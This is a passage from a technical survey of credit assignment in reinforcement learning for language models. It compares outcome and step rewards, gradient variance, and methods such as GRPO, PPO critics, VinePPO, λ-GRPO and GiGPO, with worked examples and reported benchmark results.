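This is consistent with the positive results, because a dataset covering all the candidates would have to be just as large. The example is artificial, since the second reward is built to cancel the clue in the first. It proves that summing step rewards can destroy the information in them, but not that this happens in real tasks.

### The base model barrier

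Policy gradient training for language models starts from a pretrained model, usually called the base model. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026) analyze how much this start helps in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*. Their model writes $H$ tokens, choosing each from $k$ options, and training adjusts only its last layer. They assume that every prompt has exactly one correct response, and that some setting of the last layer scores the correct next token above every alternative by a certain margin whenever the tokens so far are correct. The outcome reward is 1 for the exact response and 0 for anything else.

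On prompts where the base model writes the correct response with probability $\alpha$, a variant of policy gradient reduces the error to $\varepsilon$ with about $1/\alpha+1/\varepsilon$ reward queries, times a factor that depends on the margin. At $\alpha=0.05$, the $1/\alpha$ term is only 20. But if the base model does no better than guessing among $k$ options for each of $H$ tokens, $\alpha=k^{-H}$, so with 10 options and 20 tokens the learner needs about $10^{20}$ queries. The number of queries needed to reduce the average error over all prompts to $\varepsilon$ depends on the value that $\alpha$ does not exceed on a fraction $\varepsilon$ of prompts.

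Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu call this the base model barrier, and prove that for some tasks and base models no algorithm with outcome rewards can avoid it. In the worst case, better pretraining helps only by reducing the error directly. A base model pretrained on too few labeled examples to reach error $\varepsilon$ may be no better than guessing on a fraction $\varepsilon$ of prompts.

With an accurate process reward, the learner no longer needs exponentially many queries. After each token, the reward shows whether the response so far matches the correct one, so the learner can try options for the first token until one passes, then move on to the second, and so on. This takes about $Hk$ queries instead of $k^H$, or 200 instead of $10^{20}$, again multiplied by the margin factor.

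Most of this gain comes from search. If the model's own response is wrong, the learner uses the reward to assemble the correct one, then gives every token in it a weight of 1, as in supervised training. The assumed reward is also very hard to provide. A proof checker can determine whether a step is valid, but only someone who already knows the correct response can say whether a text is the beginning of it, and that person could simply train the model on the response.

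A synthetic experiment tested ordinary policy gradients without this search, using responses of 128 tokens with 32 options for each token. On four of the 32 clusters of prompts, the base model's chance of a correct response was below $10^{-12}$. Training with outcome rewards left that chance near zero, while process rewards raised the average. The failure of outcome rewards is expected, because 4,000 updates with 1,024 responses each produce only about 4 million responses, too few to make a correct one likely at that starting chance.

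The evidence from a real language model is weaker. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu sampled 64 answers to each of 500 mathematics problems and found some problems that neither Qwen3-8B nor its base model ever solved. But a model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each try has a 53% chance of failing all 64 tries, so training could have produced gains that the test missed.

The barrier is compatible with the theorem of Jia and colleagues because that theorem concerns how much data a learner needs to judge how good a trajectory is. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu count the attempts needed to find a good trajectory, and a learner with a perfect outcome reward model would still have to search for one.

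### Steps far from the outcome

Even when a model often succeeds, the outcome may carry little information about its early steps. Suppose each step has a 5% chance of making a sound solution flawed or a flawed one sound, and the answer is correct if the solution is sound at the end. With 20 steps to go, a sound solution leads to a correct answer 56% of the time and a flawed one 44%. With 50 steps to go, the figures are 50.3% and 49.7%.

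Emadi generalizes this. Let $\eta$ be the largest share of the statistical difference between two situations that can survive one step. In the example it is $(1-2\times0.05)^2=0.81$. The signal about step $t$ then shrinks at least as fast as $\eta^{H-t}$, and a test that uses only the outcomes of $n$ trajectories can reach back at most about

$$H_{\text{crit}}\approx\frac{\ln(n\Delta^2)}{\ln(1/\eta)}$$

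steps, where $\Delta^2$ measures how different the two situations were to begin with. With a million trajectories and $\Delta^2=0.1$, this critical horizon is about 110 steps at $\eta=0.9$ and 32 at $\eta=0.7$. Doubling the number of trajectories at $\eta=0.9$ adds fewer than seven steps. Checks along the way restore the signal, so a trainer doesn't have to score every step. If the signal fades at the same rate throughout, evenly spaced checks are best.

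The signal decays only if $\eta$ is below 1. If later steps neither repair flaws nor introduce them, $\eta$ is 1 and the outcome reflects an early mistake as clearly as a late one. When the signal from a step has faded, the step also has less effect on the outcome. In the example, a step 50 places from the end changes the chance of success by only half a percentage point, so misjudging it does little harm. As the policy improves, early steps matter more and become easier to judge. If the chance of a change at each step falls from 5% to 1%, the same early step changes the chance of success by 36 percentage points.

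Emadi's bound also applies only to tests that use nothing between step $t$ and the outcome. A learner that can recognize sound and flawed solutions could estimate how often each kind stays sound or flawed from one step to the next, and work backward from the end. Emadi says the theorem of Jia and colleagues doesn't apply to this setting because coverage worsens exponentially with $H$. Coverage doesn't worsen that way in the two-state example because the data regularly include both states, so outcomes are enough even for long solutions. For a language model, the hard part is recognizing that two different texts are in the same state.

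### Which setting language-model training resembles

A language model trained with a policy gradient has to explore, but it can usually solve some of the problems before training starts. If it solves a problem 5% of the time, a group of 64 answers has a 96% chance of containing at least one correct answer. The analysis of the base model barrier suggests that outcome rewards are enough in such cases, which is consistent with DeepSeek-R1's success. At a success rate of 0.1%, only 6% of groups contain a correct answer, and in the rest the outcome rewards contribute nothing to a GRPO update.

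Coverage is harder to judge. When the state is the whole text so far, coverage is so poor that this theorem by Jia and colleagues guarantees very little, and so does their bound for inexact advantages. In practice, a model can treat different wordings of the same partial solution alike, so the effective coverage is probably much better, though none of these theorems shows how much better.

How the goal depends on individual steps also varies by task. A formal proof is like the combination lock because every tactic must be valid, but the proof checker labels validity accurately and automatically. An informal solution can still succeed after a mistake, because the model can correct it. Agent tasks with separate checks, such as those in AppWorld, come closer to an additive goal when the reward is the fraction of checks passed.

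Step rewards could help most on problems that the model never solves, but good step rewards are also hardest to get for those problems. Rollouts from the policy fail from every point, so every step gets a score of zero, and a validity check can't distinguish a useful step from a pointless one. Information about which steps are useful has to come from outside the policy, for example from a stronger prover, a reference solution or a person who can see where the solution should go.

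## Variance in the gradient estimate

A model that already solves some of its training problems can learn from outcome rewards, because on average they move its parameters in the right direction. But each update uses an estimate from one batch of attempts, and another batch would give a different estimate. The *variance* of an unbiased estimate is its average squared distance from the true gradient. Averaging over $N$ independent attempts divides the variance by $N$, so halving the typical error takes four times as many attempts. The error has to be small compared with the gradient, so researchers often use the *signal-to-noise ratio*, which is the mean of the estimate divided by its standard deviation.

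### When the steps' rewards add up

Suppose a task has 20 independent steps. The policy completes each one correctly with probability 0.5, and each correct step earns 1 point. One step's reward has a variance of $0.5\times0.5=0.25$. Variances of independent quantities add, so the total reward has a variance of 5. The variance of a step's weight depends on which rewards the trainer includes in it.

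| Weight | Step 1 | Step 11 | Step 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full return | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Reward-to-go | 5 | 2.5 | 0.25 |
| Own reward | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Suppose we give each step its own logistic parameter and subtract the average weight as a baseline. The score is then $+0.5$ for a right step and $-0.5$ for a wrong one, and the true gradient is 0.25. With the full return, the other 19 steps add noise with a variance of 4.75 to the weight. Multiplying by the squared score gives a gradient variance of 1.19, or a standard deviation more than four times the true gradient. Reducing the standard error to a fifth of the true gradient takes 475 attempts. With reward-to-go, it takes 225 attempts for step 11. With the step's own reward, every attempt gives exactly 0.25, so one attempt is enough.

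Dropping the later rewards doesn't bias the gradient estimate here because the current action doesn't affect them, so their product with the action's score averages to zero. This no longer holds when steps affect each other. Suppose step 1 offers a shortcut that earns its point for certain but lowers the chance of getting each later step right from 0.5 to 0.4. On average, the shortcut gains half a point at step 1 and loses 1.9 points over the later steps. Weighting step 1 only by its own reward still teaches the policy to take the shortcut, and more samples reduce the variance but not the bias.

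### When every step must be right

Suppose the policy gets each of 20 steps right with probability 0.9, and the attempt earns 1 only if all of them are right. It succeeds in $0.9^{20}$, or about 12%, of attempts. Any wrong step rules out success, so getting a given step right raises the chance of success from 0 to $0.9^{19}$, or about 0.135. In *From Outcomes to Actions*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) describe this difficulty for agents, where the same correct action receives different returns in different attempts because a later mistake can ruin any of them. In this example, 86% of the attempts that get step 1 right still fail.

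With a logistic parameter for step 1 and no baseline, each successful attempt adds 0.1 to the gradient estimate and each failed attempt adds nothing. If a checker instead marks every step and the trainer weights each step by its own mark, 90% of attempts add 0.1. The table gives the number of attempts needed to estimate each gradient to within 20%.

| Steps | Success rate | Attempts with the outcome | Attempts with the step's own mark |
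|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12% | 181 | 3 |
| 40 | 1.5% | 1,670 | 3 |
| 60 | 0.18% | 13,900 | 3 |
| 100 | 0.0027% | 941,000 | 3 |

These step rewards change the training objective, but they do no harm here because the steps are independent and improving any one of them also raises the chance of success.

### Groups in which every attempt fails

When success is rare, GRPO's gradient estimate is less precise, and many groups add nothing to the gradient because every attempt in them fails. At a success rate of 5%, all 8 attempts in a group fail with probability $0.95^8$, or about 66%. The share of such groups is 35% in the 20-step example and 92% when the success rate is 1%.

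A group whose rewards are all equal has no reward variance, which is different from having low variance in the gradient estimate. *MMR1* (2025) proves that, under smoothness conditions, a small enough update improves the policy on average by at least an amount proportional to the variance of the rewards for that prompt. With rewards of 0 or 1, that variance is 0.25 at a success rate of 50% and about 0.05 at 5%. The policy learns from differences between rewards, but differences unrelated to the action being weighted add noise to the gradient estimate.

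Step rewards can distinguish between failed attempts. In *ToolVerse*, Zhou, Yue and colleagues (2026) train agents on tasks with a known sequence of correct tool calls. They score each turn and compare it with the same turn in the group's other attempts. A turn provides no learning signal if all attempts receive the same score, but a group in which every attempt fails can still contribute through its other turns. In the 20-step example, the scores of 8 attempts differ at any given step 57% of the time, and almost every group has at least one step where they differ.

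In *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching*, Fu, Frans and colleagues (2026) take a list of intermediate results from a reference solution and reward each segment of an attempt for the new results it reaches. On mathematics problems that a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model had failed in all 16 attempts, about 95% of trajectories were usable for training, compared with 0.2% under outcome rewards.

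A usable trajectory can still carry an incorrect signal. Suppose 8 failed attempts deserve the same score, but a judge's errors make their scores differ by 0.01. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which turns these errors into weights of about $\pm1$, as large as the weights in a group with real successes. This may partly explain why Fu and colleagues got better results without this division. On their hardest synthetic mathematics problems, the success rate was 19.1% without it and 7.1% with it.

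### Signal and noise as tasks get longer

In *H1*, Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) analyze a chain of $H$ steps in which the policy earns a reward only if every step is right. They assume that each step depends on a skill with its own parameters, that each step's accuracy stays bounded away from 0 and 1 as the chain grows, and that the trainer subtracts a constant baseline. The squared signal-to-noise ratio of the gradient estimate is then proportional to the number of attempts times the chance of success. The batch must therefore grow exponentially with $H$ to achieve a fixed share of the improvement a noiseless gradient would give.

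Their exact formula gives the number of attempts needed for half of the noiseless improvement. For the first step of the 90% example, that number is about 14 when the task has 20 steps and about 560 when it has 60. The noiseless improvement is also about 4,600 times smaller at 60 steps, because the gradient shrinks.

With step rewards, each step earns 1 point if it and all earlier steps are right. The noise at a step then depends mostly on how often the policy reaches it without a mistake, and much less on how often the policy finishes. The policy can learn early steps at once, but it can't yet learn the last step of a 60-step task, which it reaches without a mistake in only 0.2% of attempts. Training therefore has to progress from the early steps to the later ones. For a step that the policy already reaches regularly, the batch needs to grow only in proportion to $H$. It has to grow because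 a longer chain requires a lower error rate per step, so the trainer needs more attempts to observe a mistake.

Motwani and colleagues prove the same linear growth for outcome rewards when the trainer starts with short chains and gradually lengthens them. They tested this curriculum on a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model from 2024, using chains of grade-school problems. The model solved 3.6% of five-problem chains before training. Training only on such chains lowered this to 1.5%, while the curriculum raised it to 9.8% with the same computation. Step rewards therefore aren't always necessary for long tasks, provided the trainer can build shorter versions of them.

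The experiment also shows that it is too optimistic to assume errors are independent. The untrained model solved 82.8% of single problems, so with independent errors it would have solved two in a row 68.5% of the time, but it did so only 35.1% of the time. Motwani and colleagues include a separate factor in their model for skills that only longer chains require, such as keeping track of earlier results.

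Fu and colleagues analyze more general tasks, in which $n$ intermediate results can depend on one another. Once the prerequisites of a result have been reached, the policy reaches that result with a fixed probability $p$, independently of the rest. They assume that the scores for different results are independent, and they use no baseline. The signal-to-noise ratio with an outcome reward is then of order $p^{n/2}$, and its square, of order $p^n$, agrees with the result for chains. If the trainer weights each turn by its own progress, the ratio grows like $\sqrt n$ for independent subtasks and stays constant for a chain. In the worst case it falls like $1/\sqrt n$. This happens when many results depend on one unlikely early result, so that they are nearly always reached or missed together.

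A third option is to give the whole trajectory one weight, the fraction of results reached. Fu and colleagues find that the ratio for this weighting falls as $1/\sqrt n$ in both the independent case and the chain. These formulas omit constants, and GRPO does subtract an average. The following table therefore gives the ratio for one attempt with independent steps at 90% accuracy, assuming that a single parameter sets the accuracy of every step.

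| Steps | Baseline | Outcome | Fraction right, whole attempt | Each step's own mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | None | 0.37 | 0.08 | 13.4 |
| 20 | Average | 0.42 | 0.67 | 1.7 |
| 100 | None | 0.005 | 0.03 | 30 |
| 100 | Average | 0.005 | 0.70 | 3.8 |

Rewarding each step with its own mark gives the highest ratio in every row. At 20 steps, partial credit for the whole attempt is worse than the plain outcome reward without a baseline. When the trainer subtracts the average reward, partial credit is better than the plain outcome, and its ratio no longer falls with length. The average is a poor baseline for step marks because the rare wrong steps have scores nine times as large as those of right steps. *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning* (2026) likewise describes the expected reward as the best baseline only under suitable conditions.

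In the experiments of Fu and colleagues, step rewards also had a larger advantage on longer problems. On synthetic mathematics problems with a length setting of 8, outcome rewards reached a success rate of 68.4% and segment rewards 65.2%. At 16, outcome rewards reached 8.4% and segment rewards 41.5%, and at 24 they reached 9.1% and 19.1%. A language model judged progress in these runs, so the gains occurred despite some scoring errors.

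In *Agentic ESOpt*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) derive much slower growth, with the variance of the gradient under a terminal return roughly proportional to $H$. They hold the variance of the return fixed and assume that the return depends only weakly on any single action. Their result is compatible with the exponential ones, which measure the noise relative to a signal that shrinks as success becomes rarer. They use it to argue for evolution strategies, which try random changes to the model's parameters and so avoid summing scores over actions. On Sudoku puzzles with 15 blanks, their method beat the best reinforcement learning run by 12.5 percentage points, but this is a difference of only four puzzles in a test set of 32.

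Noise can also destabilize training. *The Optimal Token Baseline* (2026) reports that high gradient variance caused the size of the gradient to surge suddenly and training eventually to collapse, even with group averages as baselines. In a search task, Jiang and colleagues found that a fixed baseline of this kind matched the values of later states less closely as they allowed more turns.

### How much of the variance is useful

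Li (2025), in *The Variance of Thought*, traces the variance of the return to individual choices. When the environment adds no randomness, as in writing a single answer, the variance of an undiscounted return is a sum of one term per step:

$$\operatorname{Var}(R)=\sum_{t=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}\big[\sigma_\pi^2(s_t)\big],\qquad \sigma_\pi^2(s)=\operatorname{Var}_{a\sim\pi}\big[Q^\pi(s,a)\big].$$

A state adds to the sum only if the choice made there affects the result. In the additive example, every step contributes 0.25. In the all-or-nothing example, the first step contributes 1.5% of the total and the last step 11%, because the first step has little effect on the outcome while 19 others are still to come.

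This variance also limits how quickly the policy can find a better action. The policy needs on average at least $1+c^2/\sigma_\pi^2(s)$ draws to sample an action whose advantage is at least $c$. Suppose a state has one action that always succeeds, the policy chooses it 1% of the time, and every other action fails. The variance is 0.0099 and the successful action's advantage is 0.99, so the bound is 100 draws, which is exactly the average for a 1% chance. The variance at a state is at most one minus the sum of the squared action probabilities, which can be computed without rollouts, so it must be small where the model writes one token with probability 0.99. It can also be small where the next token is uncertain, for example when two phrasings are about equally likely but lead to the same answer.

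### Noise in the step scores

The advantage of step rewards shrinks when a learned scorer supplies them. If each score has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.3 (a variance of 0.09), summing 20 scores adds 1.8 to the variance of the first step's weight. The outcome reward in the all-or-nothing example has a variance of only 0.11, so the summed scores would be much noisier.

Errors within one solution are unlikely to be independent, because the same scorer reads the same text and a confident style can mislead it at every step. With a correlation of 0.5 between any two errors, the added variance is 18.9 instead of 1.8. Doubling the number of steps doubles the added variance when errors are independent, but nearly quadruples it when they are correlated like this. (Errors in a predicted chance of success are an exception, since they cancel when the trainer sums the changes from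 step to step.)

Zhang, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *Are Full Rollouts Necessary for On-Policy Distillation?*, study scores that become less reliable along the text. As a student's answer moves away from anything the teacher would write, the teacher's judgments of later tokens get worse. If the errors are independent and the standard deviation at token $k$ is $\delta k$, the weight of token $t$ in a text of $T$ tokens has a mean squared error of

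$$\delta^2\sum_{k=t}^{T}k^2.$$

For the first token this grows like $T^3$, so doubling the length makes it about eight times as large. In a simple navigation task, summed scores worked when the teacher and the student initially headed for targets up to 45 degrees apart. At 60 degrees and above, noise from late positions disrupted the early ones, while training on each position's own score stayed stable.

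Zhang and colleagues' language-model experiments used only each token's own score, and the results suggest that the late scores add little. When they limited training to the first tenth of the maximum answer length, average accuracy on three mathematics competitions rose from 73.0% to 74.1% for one 1.5-billion-parameter student and fell from 54.8% to 53.3% for another, while training took about a fifth of the time or less. The late scores may have been as much redundant as noisy, since a student that has learned how the teacher starts a solution may already be able to continue it.

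Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026) prove in *On Training in Imagination* that independent reward errors with a mean of zero leave the REINFORCE gradient unbiased, and that the variance they add falls as the number of rollouts rises. Noisy scores are therefore a reasonable choice in some cases if they use less of the budget than exact scores. As a rough guide, the better option has the smaller product of budget used per rollout and variance per rollout. Suppose generating a rollout uses 5 units of budget and its true reward has a variance of 0.25. If an exact score uses another 10 units, the product is $15\times0.25=3.75$. If a noisy score uses another 1 unit and its errors have variance $v$, the product is $6\times(0.25+v)$, which is smaller when $v$ is below 0.375.

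A checker that makes mistakes at fixed rates also weakens the signal. If it passes 80% of correct answers and 30% of incorrect ones, the average reward is 0.3 plus half the true success rate, so the expected gradient keeps its direction but is half as long. According to *Rate or Fate?* (2026), training then needs about twice as many steps but reaches the same result. That estimate leaves out sampling noise. If the variance stays about the same, a gradient half as long takes four times as many attempts to estimate with the same relative precision.

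*Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) concludes instead that such errors lower the final accuracy. The difference probably comes from its use of a penalty that pulls the policy towards a reference model, since a weaker reward leaves the policy closer to that model. In both analyses, the checker's error rates depend only on whether the answer is correct. A step scorer that gives higher scores to a certain style breaks this condition, and its errors change the direction of the gradient.

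The step scores in the experiments of Fu and colleagues probably suffered from both noise and a mismatched goal. When a language model judged whether each segment was logically correct, the success rate on problems with a length setting of 8 was 32.9%, compared with 68.4% with outcome rewards alone. The judge saw each segment without the preceding text, which may have added noise. In their own method, Fu and colleagues found that showing the judge everything written so far made the segment rewards less noisy. But correctness is also a different goal from solving the problem, so noise can't account for the whole gap.

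### Trading variance for bias

A sampled outcome is an unbiased but noisy measure of how good a step was. A learned score is less noisy but may be biased. Suppose the true chance of success after a step is 0.8 and a scorer always predicts 0.7. Its squared error is 0.01. The average of $n$ sampled outcomes has an expected squared error of $0.16/n$, so it is more accurate than the scorer once $n$ exceeds 16.

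During training, $n$ is effectively the number of times the policy faces a similar choice. In a rare situation, $n$ may be only a handful, and the scorer is then more reliable than the outcomes. If a habit appears in thousands of attempts, the noise in the outcomes averages out, while the scorer's error of 0.1 pushes the policy the same way in every update. That error is harmless only if the scorer also makes it for the alternatives, because it then acts as a baseline. Learned scores are therefore more useful early in training, and outcomes are more useful later, when small differences between good steps matter more. The factor $\lambda$ in generalized advantage estimation lets a trainer adjust the balance between the two.

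Long tasks make a step's advantage harder to estimate, whether with rollouts or a value network. In the all-or-nothing example, getting the first step right raises the chance of success from 0.122 to 0.135, an advantage of 0.0135. By Li's formula, it takes about 640 rollouts after that step to reduce the standard error to the size of the advantage. The rollouts needed grow exponentially with the number of steps remaining, and starting new rollouts from the middle of an attempt doesn't avoid this growth. A value network needs no rollouts to score a step, but a prediction error of 0.02 would hide the advantage, which shrinks to 0.0002 in a 60-step task.

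The error of such a network therefore has to be small relative to the value it predicts. Li proposes training the network to predict the logarithm of the chance of success. Each correct step in the example raises that logarithm by 0.105, however many steps remain, so the network no longer has to detect ever smaller differences. Li predicts that such networks will do best on long tasks, but this still needs to be tested experimentally.

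## Finding step-level credit from a terminal reward alone

A step's advantage can be hard to estimate on a long task, but the final reward is the only reward needed. The advantage is a change in the chance of success, and a trainer can estimate that chance from outcomes. Some methods train a second network to predict it, and some sample extra continuations. Others estimate it from attempts already in the batch, which takes almost no extra computation.

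### Learned critics

PPO's value network, also known as the critic, predicts the reward-to-go from each state. Generalized advantage estimation turns these predictions into weights. It first computes an error for each step, which is the reward received plus the new prediction minus the old one. It then adds up the errors from that step to the end, shrinking the later ones:

$$\delta_t=r_t+\gamma\,\hat V(s_{t+1})-\hat V(s_t),\qquad \hat A_t=\sum_{n=0}^{H-t}(\gamma\lambda)^n\,\delta_{t+n}.$$

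The prediction after the last step is zero. If $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ are both 1 and the only reward is an outcome reward $R$, every prediction except the first cancels, which leaves

$$\hat A_t=R-\hat V(s_t).$$

At this setting the critic only supplies a baseline, so its mistakes add noise but no bias.

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) used this setting in *T1* to train a 122-billion-parameter model on Linux terminal tasks that can take more than 300 tool calls. When an attempt ends, the task's own tests run, and the trainer puts a single reward on the last token, equal to the number of checks passed divided by 20. In the terms used here, this is an outcome reward, because no turn gets its own reward. Yang and colleagues call it a dense process reward, but it is dense only in the sense that it can take many values.

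Turns within one attempt still get different weights. If the critic predicts a reward of 0.3 before turn 10 and 0.6 before turn 11, turn 10's weight is 0.3 higher than turn 11's. That difference is the critic's estimate of how much turn 10 contributed.

The main cost is the critic itself, a second copy of the 122-billion-parameter model that takes turns with the policy on the same hardware. It also needs training of its own before it is any use. A standard measure of its quality is explained variance,

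$$1-\frac{\operatorname{Var}(R-\hat V)}{\operatorname{Var}(R)},$$

which is 1 for perfect predictions and negative if subtracting the predictions adds noise. An untrained critic started at $-33.6$, so its errors had almost 35 times the variance of the rewards. After a warm-up on about 14,600 other tasks, the critic stayed above zero from the first update and leveled off between 0.71 and 0.86.

With a critic, one attempt per task is enough, so a batch of 512 attempts covers 512 tasks. GRPO has to repeat each task several times and wait for the slowest attempt in every group. PPO with a critic raised the model's success rate on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1 from 49.4% to 64.0% at the best checkpoint. After 10 updates, PPO scored 56.2%, while GRPO, with the same training tasks and reward, scored 51.7%. GRPO's score was the same after 20 updates, the only other GRPO checkpoint that Yang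 and colleagues evaluated. PPO's four-task lead after 10 updates is weak evidence that the critic made the difference, because repeated evaluations of one checkpoint varied by about three tasks.

A better critic did not always produce a better policy. In earlier runs with a 27-billion-parameter model, the critic's explained variance became positive by step 30 instead of step 50 when its learning rate was higher, but the policy's reward stayed flat.

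### Extra rollouts

For text, a trainer can check the critic directly, because feeding the model the first part of an answer returns it to that point. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2025) uses this property throughout training in place of a critic. It splits each answer into steps, samples $K$ continuations from the start of every step, and uses the share that end correctly as the value there. Every token in a step gets the same weight, which is the next value minus the current one. Other methods use such rollouts to train a scorer, but *VinePPO* samples them from the current policy and computes the weights directly from them, so the gradient is unbiased even at $K=1$. The policy does not train on the continuations.

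In one of their examples, the model has a 40% chance of solving a problem about complex numbers. In the first line it only says that it will expand a product, and the chance stays at 40%. The second line expands the product correctly, and the chance rises to 100% and stays there for the last three lines. The second line gets $+0.6$ and the others get 0, whereas GRPO would give all five lines the same positive weight. Most steps in their data likewise had little or no effect on the chance of success.

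Kazemnejad and colleagues also tested how well PPO's critic estimates these values, using 256 continuations per position as the reference. On the MATH dataset with DeepSeekMath 7B, a small model from 2024, the critic was off by 0.11 on average and the method's estimates by 0.03. The critic's errors grew towards the end of the answer. The strongest evidence against the critic came from a test of whether it assigned the highest value to the best of five possible next steps from the same position. For most of training, it did so little more often than chance.

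This critic had an explained variance of 0.7 to 0.9, about the same as the one in *T1*. The two findings are compatible, because explained variance mostly measures whether the critic can tell easy problems from hard ones. Suppose the policy solves half of the problems 95% of the time and the other half 5% of the time. A critic that can only tell which half a problem belongs to has an explained variance of 0.81, yet it gives every step within a problem the same value. In *T1*, some tasks have about 35 checks and the median task has four, so a critic could explain much of the variance just by recognizing the tasks with many checks. Such a critic is a useful baseline, but its explained variance doesn't show that it can evaluate individual turns.

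The table shows the percentage of test problems solved. PPO and VinePPO differ only in how they estimate values, and both use the same settings, which were tuned for PPO.

| Model | Test | GRPO | PPO | VinePPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RhoMath 1.1B | Grade-school problems | 44.6 | 50.1 | 53.4 |
| RhoMath 1.1B | MATH | 17.8 | 18.1 | 23.0 |
| DeepSeekMath 7B | Grade-school problems | 74.8 | 78.9 | 80.1 |
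| DeepSeekMath 7B | MATH | 36.4 | 42.8 | 46.0 |

These runs used $K=9$ continuations per step. The smaller model's accuracy on MATH was 19.9% with $K=1$ and 21.2% with $K=3$, so even one continuation per step gave higher accuracy than the critic.

Sampling made each VinePPO iteration up to five times slower than a PPO iteration for the smaller model and up to twice as slow for the larger one. VinePPO still reached PPO's best accuracy sooner because it needed fewer updates. The smaller model needed 9 times fewer updates and a third of the time, and the larger model needed 2.8 times fewer updates and two thirds of the time. VinePPO also doesn't need a critic, which saves 112 GB of memory for a 7-billion-parameter model.

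The method would need much more compute for current reasoning models. If an answer has $n$ steps of equal length, a continuation covers a little over half the answer on average, so the trainer generates extra text about $K(n+1)/2$ times as long as the answer. At $K=9$, this is about 50 times the answer's length for 10 steps and 450 times for 100 steps. A trainer could reduce this by using longer steps or sampling from only some positions, but the credit would be coarser.

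### Openings that several answers share

GRPO already does something similar without any extra sampling. Suppose three of the six answers in a group begin with the same tokens, J, K and L. At each of these tokens, the state and action are the same in all three answers, so the score vector is too. The update multiplies that vector by each answer's weight and adds the results, which is the same as multiplying it by three times the average weight. That average depends on the mean reward of these three answers, which estimates the value after JKL from three rollouts.

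Sullivan and Koller prove that GRPO with outcome rewards is equivalent to a method with step rewards. They assume that the loss averages over all tokens in the group, instead of first averaging within each answer, and that the trainer makes one update per batch, so clipping has no effect. The implicit reward for a step is the mean outcome reward of all answers that share the text through that step. After an answer diverges from all the others, the rest of it gets that answer's own outcome reward.

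How much step-level credit this provides depends on how much text the answers share before they diverge. In one training run with groups of six answers, only 12 of 6,700 groups had no overlap, and with groups of 36 there was always some. But a common opening phrase is enough to count as overlap. The share of tokens in common openings grew as training made the answers more alike, so the credit is most detailed when the answers being compared vary least.

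Sullivan and Koller see a flaw in how GRPO uses this implicit reward. In their example, the three answers that begin with JKL have rewards of 1, 0 and 0, and the other three answers have 0.5 each. The best answer gets a weight of $+1.55$, and the two failures get $-1.11$ each. The weights for JKL therefore add up to $-0.66$, and the update makes the opening of the best answer less likely. Their fix, λ-GRPO (its λ is unrelated to the one in generalized advantage estimation), divides each token's contribution by the number of answers that share it, so the total for JKL becomes $-0.22$.

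In a small artificial test of the idea, GPT-2 makes four left-or-right moves. One path earns 1, the seven others that start with the same move earn $-1$, and the eight that start with the opposite move earn 0.7. By the end of training, the GRPO policy never chose the best path, while the λ-GRPO policy chose it 75% of the time. The GRPO policy had found the path early on, but the path's first move earns $-0.75$ on average if the later moves are random, so the policy learned to avoid that move.

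This is a real failure of exploration, but the count that λ-GRPO removes is needed to make the baseline cancel. Suppose ten answers reach a state where two continuations both succeed 80% of the time, and the group's average is 50%. Without the division by the standard deviation, both continuations have an average advantage of $0.8-0.5=0.3$. Nine answers take the common continuation, whose score is $0.1$, and one takes the rare continuation, whose score is $-0.9$. GRPO's update is $9\times0.1\times0.3-0.9\times0.3=0$, as it should be for equally good continuations. If each continuation counts only once, the update is $0.1\times0.3-0.9\times0.3=-0.24$, which favors the rare one. In a state that is worse than average, the same effect favors the common one. λ-GRPO therefore no longer follows the gradient of the expected reward.

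λ-GRPO still did well in the paper's tests, and it added about ten seconds to each training run. Without a penalty for moving away from the original model, a distilled 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 55.8% accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks with λ-GRPO and 48.4% with GRPO. With the penalty, the averages were 57.4% and 53.9%. The model scored 51.8% before this training, so GRPO without the penalty made it worse, which is a weak baseline for comparison. For a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, λ-GRPO gained 1.6 points without the penalty and lost 0.2 with it.

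### Agents that return to the same state

Two answers that differ by a word never share their text again. Agents, however, often come back to the same web page or room by different routes. Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, use this in a method they call GiGPO. It runs eight attempts at the same task from the same start, looks up which environment states occur more than once, and compares the actions taken there. If $G(s)$ is the set of all visits to state $s$, the weight of an action is

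$$A_t=A^{E}+\omega\,A^{S}_t,\qquad A^{S}_t=\hat R_t-\operatorname*{mean}_{G(s_t)}\hat R,$$

where $A^E$ is the usual group-relative weight of the whole attempt, $\hat R_t$ is the discounted reward-to-go, and $\omega$ is 1 in the experiments. The trainer can also divide each part by its standard deviation.

In an example from WebShop, a simulated online store, an agent on a results page opens the second item, which is wrong, then goes back, opens the first item and buys it. In another attempt, the agent moves on to the next page of results and fails. All three clicks start from the same page. With a discount factor of 0.9 and the purchase one step after opening the right item, their rewards-to-go are 0.73 for the second item, 0.9 for the first item and 0 for the next page. Subtracting their mean of 0.54 gives $+0.19$, $+0.36$ and $-0.54$. The order is sensible, but the wrong click still gets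 a positive weight, and only discounting puts it below the right one.

The next table shows success rates with Qwen2.5 models from 2024, averaged over three training runs. ALFWorld is a text simulation of household tasks.

| Model | Task | PPO | GRPO | GiGPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | ALFWorld | 54.4 | 72.8 | 86.1 |
| 1.5B | WebShop | 51.5 | 56.8 | 67.4 |
| 7B | ALFWorld | 80.4 | 77.6 | 90.2 |
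| 7B | WebShop | 68.7 | 66.1 | 75.2 |

The comparisons add 0.54 seconds to an iteration of about 363 seconds. This is roughly 0.15%, which is negligible but higher than the "less than 0.002%" that Feng and colleagues state.

GiGPO depends on states recurring. In ALFWorld, more than 65% of the states occurred at least twice. Early in training, this was partly because the agent got stuck in loops. If no state recurs, GiGPO reduces to GRPO. This is likely when an agent edits a large code base, because two attempts rarely produce identical files. Feng and colleagues suggested matching similar states instead of identical ones but did not test the idea.

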